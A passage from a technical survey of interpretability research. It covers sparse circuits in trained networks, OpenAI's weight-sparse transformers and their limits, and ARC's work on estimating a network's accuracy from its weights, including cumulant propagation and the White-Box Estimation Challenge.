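Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the numbers in three fixed positions, which the network must learn from 1,000 examples. Like the modular addition network, it groks, getting new inputs right only long after it fits the training examples.

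To count the neurons the network needed, Merrill and colleagues removed as many as they could without changing its predictions, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights. The number left fell by orders of magnitude just as accuracy on new inputs jumped. Three of the five runs ended with six neurons and two with eight. Until shortly before the jump, these neurons' weights were about as large as the other neurons'. Those weights then grew rapidly while the rest shrank. Merrill and colleagues call this a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises badly and a sparse one that displaces it.

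Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of the three inputs its own neuron, and Merrill and colleagues found a similar design with six, so they suspect that the network uses something of this kind. But four neurons would do. If $X$ is the sum of the three inputs, the answer is

$$1+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(X-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(X+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-X-1),$$

where the 1 comes from a neuron that is always on. For $X=3,1,-1,-3$ this gives $1,-1,1,-1$, as it should. None of the runs found this solution, so training produced a sparse network but not the sparsest one.

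*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) studies the same task and gives a similar account of the early phase, in which a dense solution can fit the examples through incidental patterns in the irrelevant inputs. Dense solutions do not always give way to sparse ones, however. Newgas's network for the AND of every pair also had weight decay, but it stayed dense even with one neuron available for each pair. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Parity has a single output that depends on three inputs, so more than 990 neurons are no longer needed once the network has learned the rule. The AND task has 4,950 outputs, and every neuron can contribute to all of them.

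### Penalising long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, encouraged sparsity deliberately. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), imitates the way brains economise on wiring. It gives every neuron a position $x$ along its layer and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,\qquad d_{ij}=A\,|x_i-x_j|+y,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $y$ is the distance between layers. With $A=2$ and $y=0.1$, a connection that crosses half the width of the layer costs 11 times as much as one that runs straight ahead. At regular intervals, BIMT also swaps neurons within a layer if that shortens the wiring, which leaves the function unchanged. Setting $A$ to zero gives the ordinary L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero wherever they are.

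When Liu and colleagues trained a network on two formulas with no inputs in common, it split into two halves. Their network for addition modulo 59 formed three visible modules, but none could do the task alone. Removing one module cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. This makes sense if each module narrows down the answer in its own way, as the frequencies do in other modular addition networks. A network with sparse weights can therefore still depend on all of its modules for a single task.

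Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on three sets of formulas rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11.

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) helps circuit discovery in digit classifiers. For a circuit that detects closed loops, the average gap between the circuit's scores and the network's was 8.94 after ordinary training, 2.34 with the L1 penalty alone and 1.27 with BIMT. For straight lines, the L1 penalty was almost as good as BIMT (1.38 against 1.33). Most of the improvement therefore came from plain sparsity. Some of the improvement may not be real, because penalising weights could shrink the scores and therefore the gaps between them.

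### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI replaced the penalty with a hard limit. They trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update all the weights as usual, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each matrix, keep a fixed share of the weights, chosen by size, and set the others to zero.

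The share of nonzero weights starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training, ending at about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. Training also updates the weights that are zero, so a connection it has removed can come back. At many points, the networks also keep only the largest quarter of the activations.

The online note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains why one would make the weights sparse rather than only the activations. Zero weights guarantee that units interact sparsely, without the interference weights that arise when features overlap.

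OpenAI's researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network has to choose between two continuations, such as two kinds of closing bracket. For each task they learned a mask over the nodes, as described in the section on circuit discovery, and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

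In a comparison of a sparse and a dense network that were equally good at predicting code, the sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. The comparison somewhat favours the sparse network, because the search removes nodes but the main measure of size is the number of edges. The dense network keeps every connection between its remaining nodes, which is many more than the sparse network has.

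In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on networks trained on simple English stories, counting nodes rather than edges. The sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse networks had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin than on the other tasks. The advantage therefore also appears when counting nodes, but it varies with the task.

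### A circuit that closes strings

A Python string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and likewise for single quotes. In the task, the opening mark and the bracket before it form one token, either `("` or `('`. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP block, a "quote detector" neuron is positive on both tokens. A "quote type" neuron is positive on the double quote and negative on the single one.
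2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key, which determines where the head attends, and the type as its value, which is what it copies.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so it attends to the token with the largest key. That token is the opening quote.
4. The head writes the copied value to the residual stream. A positive value favours a double closing quote and a negative one favours a single quote.

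To illustrate the copying with made-up numbers, suppose the text has 20 tokens, the query is 1, and the key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere. Attention is proportional to the exponential of query times key, so the opening quote receives $e^6/(e^6+19)$, or about 95%, of the attention. If the value is 1 at a double opening quote, −1 at a single one, and 0 at all other tokens, the head outputs about 0.95 for a double quote and −0.95 for a single one.

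The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections, so even in this sparse network most of their connections serve some other purpose. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the circuit still does the task when the rest of the network is removed, and the network fails when the circuit's few edges are deleted. The deletion test is convincing here because the same few nodes are also enough to do the task. It would mean little in a network where many neurons contribute to each task, because almost any deletion there does damage.

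A harder task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit for this averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 50 average 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10. The network should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It made this mistake even before pruning, as did dense networks of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the circuit than a low loss on the original task, because it concerns new inputs and the whole network. But the circuit's six channels have 283 connections, so tracing it without knowing the task would be much harder.

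### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

Drori found that the pruning method can return circuits that the full network doesn't use. One experiment used a nonsensical task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, in effect building a new program from the nodes it kept. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

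Other circuits performed a real task, but did it differently from the original network. One head originally found the name by attending to it, but after pruning it attended equally to every token and relied on values that were large only for names. Some nodes also changed their meaning. For example, one that was positive on male names in the full network was negative on female names after pruning.

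A further test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can predict the pronoun from the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. Drori pruned one network 100 times on sentences whose names differed in gender and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero because they relied on the second name.

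These results don't refute the string-closing circuit, which OpenAI's researchers also checked by hand. Drori used different networks, and replaced nodes with zero instead of their average because that gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, but with them the pronoun circuit had about 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. In a comment on the post, one of the developers of parameter decomposition suggests that method's remedy of ablating random or deliberately damaging subsets of the unused nodes instead of all of them at once.

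*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that its circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. The test replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with its value on other inputs, and swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is faithful, neither change should hurt the model's performance.

### Bridges to an existing dense network

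So far, the circuits come from networks trained to be sparse. To connect them to an existing dense network, OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse network alongside it, with a bridge before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which maps the dense network's activations to the sparse network's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. Both are linear maps, except that the encoder then keeps only the largest values.

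In addition to predicting the next token, training requires three things:

- Each encoder and decoder should accurately predict the other network's activity.
- If the dense network runs up to some layer and the sparse one finishes the job, the output should match the dense network's.
- The same should hold if the sparse network starts and the dense one finishes.

With $L$ blocks there are $2^L$ ways to mix the two networks, but training tests only those with a single switch.

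A bridge can carry an experiment from one network to the other. The researchers chose a node in a sparse circuit, such as the one that records the quote type. Let $s$ be its value on the actual text and $s'$ its value on the same text with the other kind of quote. They then changed the dense network's activity by

$$\Delta h=\alpha\,(s'-s)\,r,$$

where $r$ is the node's row in the decoder, rescaled to suit the dense network, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. In a four-layer dense network, this sharply raised the probability of a single quote after a double one had opened the string. A similar edit, to a node that tracks whether a line should end in a colon, worked less well.

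The edits show that the dense network has a direction with the expected effect, but not that it computes the quote type with one detector and one classifier. The bridges compare the networks only between blocks, and two blocks can turn the same inputs into the same outputs in different ways. For example, Hänni and colleagues' sparse design and Newgas's dense one both compute the AND of every pair, so a bridge after the readout could match them closely. But a circuit with a few neurons per pair would be wrong for the dense network, which uses the whole layer for each pair.

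Bridges limit how far the two computations can diverge, because the two have to match at every block boundary. The bridges could show in which block a quantity first appears, and changing that quantity in both networks could show whether later blocks use it in the same way. Studying the steps within a block would require testing the dense network's own neurons. OpenAI's researchers call the results preliminary. To save computing power, they suggest training a bridged sparse network only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception.

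### Explaining one weight at a time

If sparse training separates a network's functions, single weights should be easier to explain too. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on the MLP weights of four networks in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write short Python functions describing those places. One function returns "true" if the current token is "import" or "from".

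To score a function, they measured the network's loss with the weight intact ($\mathcal L$), with the weight removed ($\mathcal L_{\text{off}}$), and with the weight present only where the function is true ($\mathcal L_f$). The share of the damage that the function accounts for is

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\mathcal L_f-\mathcal L}{\mathcal L_{\text{off}}-\mathcal L}.$$

If the loss is 2.000 with the weight intact, 2.010 with it removed, and 2.001 with it kept only where the function is true, the recovery is 0.9. The reverse test kept the weight only where the function is false, which should recover almost nothing. A weight passed if the recovery was at least 0.75, the reverse recovery was at most 0.25, and the function was true for no more than half of the tokens.

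With 100 candidate functions per weight, some pass by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested the best function on new text, and then on ten further samples, where the average score had to be reliably high. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed:

| Network | Original text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse network (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
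| Drori's sparse network (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two networks give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the share of explainable weights is about six times as high in the sparse network as in the dense one. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the networks' ranking. In the sparse networks, about a quarter of the weights whose removal had a large effect passed.

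Sparse weights can also be described more specifically than the neuron they feed into. One neuron in OpenAI's network responds to numbers, and each of its nine nonzero incoming weights has its own description, such as one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse network failed the strictest test. Some may have roles that a short function of nearby tokens can't express. One weight in a string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function took only the current token as input, and 0.83 when it also took the previous eight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also note that their functions describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. The test would be of little use on a small network with dense participation. A weight that matters about equally on every input can't pass, because the test allows only functions that are true at most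 half of the time, and none of these could account for the weight's effect.

### What density saves

The drawbacks of sparse training suggest that density is useful. For a network of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* estimates that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. It adds that nobody has scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. OpenAI suggests either extracting sparse circuits from existing dense networks or making training for interpretability more efficient.

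Part of this inefficiency comes from the hardware rather than from sparsity itself. AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the units that can handle scattered weights. Current training methods add to the inefficiency by leaving many neurons unused.

Sparse networks do better than dense ones with the same number of nonzero weights. When OpenAI's researchers kept that number fixed and made the network larger, both its predictions and its circuits improved. A larger network has more places to put the same number of connections, and their placement also carries information. Dense networks are therefore efficient when neurons or chip time are scarce, but not when the limit is on the number of connections.

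This explains much of the evidence better than a general claim that density is either avoidable or necessary. The parity network had far more neurons than it needed and became sparse. Arora and colleagues found small neuron circuits in ordinary language models, which have hundreds of thousands of neurons. Newgas's widest network is harder to explain, because it stayed dense even though neurons weren't scarce. Newgas attributes this partly to weight decay, and training the same network with OpenAI's limit on the number of weights would test that explanation.

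In a very small network, the scarcity of neurons is hard to avoid. ARC's 16-neuron network has 432 weights, and keeping one in ten would leave 43, fewer than three per neuron. A 160-neuron network could have 432 nonzero weights and still be sparse, since it would have 27,360 weights in total. If it matched the original's accuracy and had readable circuits, it would show that the task has a sparse solution. The 16-neuron network might still work differently, because it may not have enough neurons to use that solution.

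## Estimating a network's accuracy from its weights

ARC, the research group behind AlgZoo, holds that explaining why a trained network performs well means deducing from its weights how well it performs. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. The weights determine the network's accuracy even when it has no separable parts. The deduction can use all the neurons at once, so nobody has to isolate part of the network or find a role for each neuron.

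Sampling estimates a network's accuracy by running it on random inputs and counting the right answers, which assumes that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. A mechanistic estimate, which is derived from the weights, can't assume that. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network for which a crude argument from the weights suggests an average output of 0, but which outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. If there are $2^{20}$ possible inputs, or about a million, a mechanistic estimate would put it at $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the original guess of 0 for the others. If the true average is 1, ARC expects the network's structure to contain a reason, and the mechanistic estimate can rise to 1 only by using that reason.

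ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". A researcher at ARC describes the term as a rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, for the whole network or any part of it. A mechanistic method may check randomly chosen inputs but may not generalise from them.

### Two scores for an estimate

Poor mechanistic estimates are easy to produce. Without looking at the weights, for example, one could estimate that a network choosing between ten positions has an accuracy of 10%. ARC therefore scores estimates in two ways.

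One way to score a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare its squared error with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation. If the true accuracy is $p$, an estimate from $N$ random inputs has an average squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. For an accuracy of 98.5% and 1,000 inputs, the typical error is about 0.4 percentage points, so a mechanistic estimate that takes as long to compute as 1,000 runs of the network should be at least that close. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC adds random noise to the weights many times and averages the squared error over the altered networks.

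ARC conjectures that matching sampling is always possible, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a "context" that specifies which average is wanted. In the second-largest task, for instance, $c$ could be the first number in the sequence and $x$ the rest. The principle states that every network architecture has an estimator $G$, and every setting of the weights has an explanation $\pi$ about as long as the weights or shorter, such that

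$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the squared error of sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, and $G$ may take no longer than $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, up to a constant factor. The contexts keep $\pi$ from simply containing the right number, because a short explanation has no room for the answers for a huge number of different contexts.

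The principle is only that an explanation exists. A stronger version is that an algorithm can build the explanation by tracking the network's training, in about the time that training takes. ARC thinks tracking training may be necessary because someone could scramble a finished network's weights so thoroughly that nobody could recover its structure from them.

The other score is surprise accounting, which measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. A coincidence with probability $q$ counts as $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of surprise, so a 1 in 1,024 coincidence counts as 10 bits. The total is the surprise in the facts checked for the explanation plus whatever surprise remains about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. If only one in $2^{40}$ settings of the weights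 performed as well, selecting one would take about 40 bits. A much higher total means that the explanation lists facts about the network but not what connects them.

### The ten-parameter network, region by region

The trained two-number comparator from the first section, which errs on about one input in 13,000, is small enough to score fully. Once ARC has rescaled the neurons so that their input weights are 1 and −1, the recurrent weights have the form

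$$W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-a&b\\c&-d\end{pmatrix},$$

where $a$ and $d$ are positive and at most 1, and $b$ and $c$ are at least 1. Let $\Delta$ be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. The signs of the outgoing weights give $\Delta=-u\,h_1+v\,h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the final activities of the two neurons and $u$ and $v$ are positive. A negative $\Delta$ means that the network outputs position 0, which is correct when $x_0<x_1$.

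Because the network has no biases, the boundaries between its linear regions are rays from the origin. Working through the two steps gives six regions:

| First number | Second number | Neurons on | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0>0$ | $x_1>cx_0$ | first | $-u(x_1-ax_0)$ |
| $x_0>0$ | between $ax_0$ and $cx_0$ | both | $(ua+vc)x_0-(u+v)x_1$ |
| $x_0>0$ | $x_1<ax_0$ | second | $v(cx_0-x_1)$ |
| $x_0<0$ | $x_1>dx_0$ | first | $-u(x_1-bx_0)$ |
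| $x_0<0$ | between $bx_0$ and $dx_0$ | both | $(ub+vd)x_0-(u+v)x_1$ |
| $x_0<0$ | $x_1<bx_0$ | second | $v(dx_0-x_1)$ |

When only the first neuron is on, $\Delta$ is negative, and the region lies entirely on the side where $x_1$ is larger. When only the second is on, $\Delta$ is positive, and the region lies entirely on the side where $x_1$ is smaller. The network therefore makes no errors in these four regions, and all its errors fall in the two wedges where both neurons are on.

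In the wedge with positive inputs, the answer changes where $x_1=rx_0$, with $r=(ua+vc)/(u+v)$. A perfect network would have $r=1$. In both wedges of the trained network, $r$ is within about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048, of 1. A line whose slope is off by $1/2048$ makes an angle of about $1/4096$ radians with the diagonal. The two wedges together contain $1/2048$ radians of wrong answers. The test inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, so all directions in the plane are equally likely, and the error rate is

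$$\frac{1/2048}{2\pi}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This estimate is very close to the measured error rate and takes only a few operations to compute. Random testing would take far more, because a sample of 13,000 inputs would contain one error on average and none 37% of the time.

ARC's surprise accounting for this argument is as follows:

| What the argument checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
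| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient of $\Delta$ is larger in the four regions with one neuron on | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in $2^{11}$ in the two wedges | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

Rescaling the neurons and deriving the regions add no bits of surprise, because those steps would work for any weights. The calculation is essentially exact, so it leaves almost no surprise about the error rate. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that selected the network, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the wedges nearly equal.

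The count is approximate. The four bits in the third row seem unnecessary, because in each region with one neuron on, the ratio of the coefficients is $a$, $b$, $c$ or $d$, whose sizes were already checked in the second row. Removing them would reduce the total to 36. Nobody has independently measured the bits of optimisation, so "full understanding" here is a reasonable judgement. The handmade version from the first section makes no errors because it sets $a=b=c=d=1$, which closes both wedges.

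### Symmetries, and why counting regions fails

The next network that ARC analysed finds the second-largest of three numbers. It has four neurons and 32 parameters, and is 98.5% accurate. It applies four ReLUs at each of three steps, which allows up to $2^{12}=4{,}096$ activation patterns. Many of these can't occur, but ARC still considered a region-by-region argument inadequate. Instead, it used approximate symmetries of the network to avoid repeating similar calculations.

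The comparator shows how a symmetry can help. Suppose that $a=d$, $b=c$ and $u=v$. Reversing the sign of both inputs then swaps the two neurons and reverses $\Delta$, so the last three rows of the region table repeat the first three in reverse order, and only half of the regions need checking. The trained weights satisfy these equations only roughly, so one also has to check how closely they hold, which adds surprise. With six regions, this check could add as much surprise as the symmetry removes. A symmetry is more likely to be worthwhile in a larger network, where it can relate many pairs of regions.

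For the 32-parameter network, ARC produced two estimates that rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. The estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the comparator. It also used the analysis to build a version of the network by hand that is 99.99% accurate, which is good evidence that the analysis captured the algorithm and not just the accuracy.

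The approach doesn't extend to much deeper networks because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, and every region that needs its own check adds surprise. The bits of optimisation can't exceed the number of bits in the weights, which hardly grows with depth in a recurrent network because every step reuses the same weights. ARC's 432-parameter network contains 13,824 bits if each weight takes 32 bits, but it applies a ReLU 160 times, which allows up to $2^{160}$ activation patterns. Checking that many regions would also take far longer than sampling.

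### Networks with random weights

ARC's more recent work starts with untrained networks. Nearly every weight in these networks is nonzero and nearly every neuron affects every output, but there is no learned algorithm to find. This lets ARC study the difficulty of density separately from that of learned structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the work to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights and changes a little with each training step.

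In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with $n$ neurons in every layer and weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance $2/n$. The inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average of each output over these inputs, given the weights of one particular network.

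Their method, cumulant propagation, follows a summary of the activity through the network without running any inputs. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, and fourth-order ones include a measure of how heavy the tails are. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they record how far the activity is from Gaussian. The method goes through the network layer by layer:

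1. Start with the inputs, whose means and covariances are 0, whose variances are 1 and whose higher cumulants are all 0.
2. Pass the cumulants through the weight matrix, which can be done exactly. Means $\mu$ become $W\mu$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^\top$. Third-order cumulants need three copies of $W$, and so on.
3. Pass them through the ReLU with an approximate formula, keeping only cumulants up to some order $K$.
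4. Repeat for each layer, and report the means at the output.

### One ReLU layer with numbers

The following example has two inputs and two neurons, with

$$z_1=x_1,\qquad z_2=0.6x_1+0.8x_2,\qquad h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

Before the ReLU, both sums have mean 0 and variance $1$ (for $z_2$, $0.6^2+0.8^2=1$), and their covariance is 0.6. After the ReLU, each neuron's output has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}=0.399$ and variance $\frac12-\frac1{2\pi}=0.341$.

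The covariance takes more work. Wu and colleagues write the ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables. For two sums with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance $\rho$, this gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{48\pi}+\dots$$

With $\rho=0.6$, the first term is 0.150, the first two add up to 0.1786, and the whole series gives 0.1796.

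Now let a neuron in the next layer compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ with $s=h_1-h_2$. The mean of $s$ is 0, and its variance is $0.341+0.341-2\times0.180=0.322$. If $s$ were Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ would be $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.227. But $s$ isn't Gaussian. For example, it is exactly 0 whenever both neurons are off. Its third cumulant is zero because swapping the neurons only reverses its sign, but its fourth cumulant is $\kappa_4=0.221$. The first correction for this is

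$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(1-\frac{\kappa_4}{24\sigma^4}\right)=0.206.$$

The example is small enough for an exact answer, so we can see what each cumulant contributes:

| What the estimate uses | Estimated mean | Random inputs needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.329 | 6 |
| Covariance as well | 0.227 | 56 |
| Fourth cumulant as well | 0.206 | 165 |
| Exact answer | 0.178 | |

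The remaining error is large because the neuron adds up only two inputs. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related values, and such sums are usually close to Gaussian. The correlations are also smaller, typically around $1/\sqrt n$. With 256 neurons that is about 0.06, which makes the third term of the covariance series about 0.0000001.

A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink like this as the layer gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle cumulants that include the same neuron more than once, by expanding powers of the ReLU as well as the ReLU itself. When $K$ is odd, they also track one summary number for the next order. Without these two changes, the method's error stopped shrinking as the networks became wider.

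### When it beats sampling

For a fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, if the target error is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method's advantage over sampling was about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants.

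These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC made little attempt to optimise the code.

The advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a sum exceeded 3, so that the average output became a probability. Sampling $N$ inputs is of little use for probabilities well below $1/N$, because it usually finds no cases. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of roughly 2 in a million, around 100 times lower than $1/5{,}695$, with a relative error below 30%.

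These results show that density alone doesn't prevent us from deducing a network's properties from its weights. In a wide random network, density even helps, because each neuron combines many small contributions that are almost independent. Such a network has no mechanism for a circuit search to find, but its average output is still predictable.

The method depends on these conditions, which small trained networks don't meet:

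- *Narrow networks.* Sums of a few terms can be far from Gaussian, as in the worked example. At small widths, adding higher cumulants can even make the estimate worse. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling if the width stays fixed while the required error keeps shrinking.
- *Deep networks.* Errors from one layer carry over into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers.
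- *Trained networks.* Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that keeps only low orders would discard them. ARC would like to supply "advice" from the training process about which ones to keep. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but ARC doesn't think this works in its current form.

ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder to analyse than ordinary layered networks, because reusing the same weights at every step lets complicated structure arise by chance.

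### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, opened a public contest on this problem. Contestants receive the weights of a random ReLU network and must estimate the average activity of its final neurons within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling. ARC said in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

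The warm-up round used networks with eight layers of 256 neurons. As AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) explains, the first main round raised the depth to 32 layers, with a budget that works out at roughly 65,000 runs of the network. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. The second round therefore uses wider and shallower networks, to make methods based on cumulants more competitive. The ratio of depth to width in Wu and colleagues' conjecture fits these results:

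| Networks | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | Cumulants beat sampling by 10 to 100 times |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Sampling beats the fourth-order version |
| Contest, Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Variations of sampling did best |
| Contest, Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Open until 17 October 2026 |

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published methods, reports one contestant's measurements of third-order cumulant propagation. The method's gain over a baseline that the survey doesn't specify fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory at 16 layers on a machine with over 60 gigabytes. A small error in the estimated means neither grows nor fades as it passes through a layer, so the errors from all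 32 layers accumulate.

Several of the best published entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 directions, chosen so that their average is exact for simple polynomials. The entry described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) scored 4.2 times better than the contest's random-sampling reference. Its squared error was 2.7 times lower, and the rest of the improvement came from using less computation than the budget allowed. Even with fixed directions, the method still runs the network on some inputs and uses the results to estimate its behaviour on the rest, which ARC's definition of "mechanistic" seems to rule out.

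Deductions from the weights worked better as an aid to sampling than as a replacement for it. An update to *A technique census of Phase 1* describes an entry that estimated the activity at layer 9 from the weights, then used the difference between this estimate and the sampled activity to correct the final answer. This lowered the squared error by 17.6%. The same team also improved third-order cumulant propagation by adding a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants. This cut its squared error by 77% at 32 layers, but it was still about eight times worse than the fixed directions.

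The survey was compiled with help from a language model and covers only contestants who published their methods, which many with good scores did not. But its finding that sampling did better on deep networks matches AIcrowd's summary. Nobody has yet found a mechanistic method that matches sampling at that depth, though this doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which concerns the best possible method. ARC offers a separate prize for the most useful algorithm, and says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling.

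### Proofs instead of estimates

Mechanistic estimates usually rely on unproven assumptions, such as independence, so they can be wrong. A proof of a network's performance avoids this risk, but it gives a bound instead of an estimate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a long time. Shorter proofs have to use the structure of the weights and usually give weaker bounds. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

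Proofs and estimates both measure an explanation by what one can deduce from it, but they treat unexplained errors differently. Suppose an argument ignores 100 small terms, each of which changes the output by 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 1. An estimate can treat them as independent, which gives a typical total of 0.1. Gross and colleagues identified the accumulation of such errors as a main obstacle to short proofs, and Yip and colleagues' bounds for modular addition were loose for the same reason.

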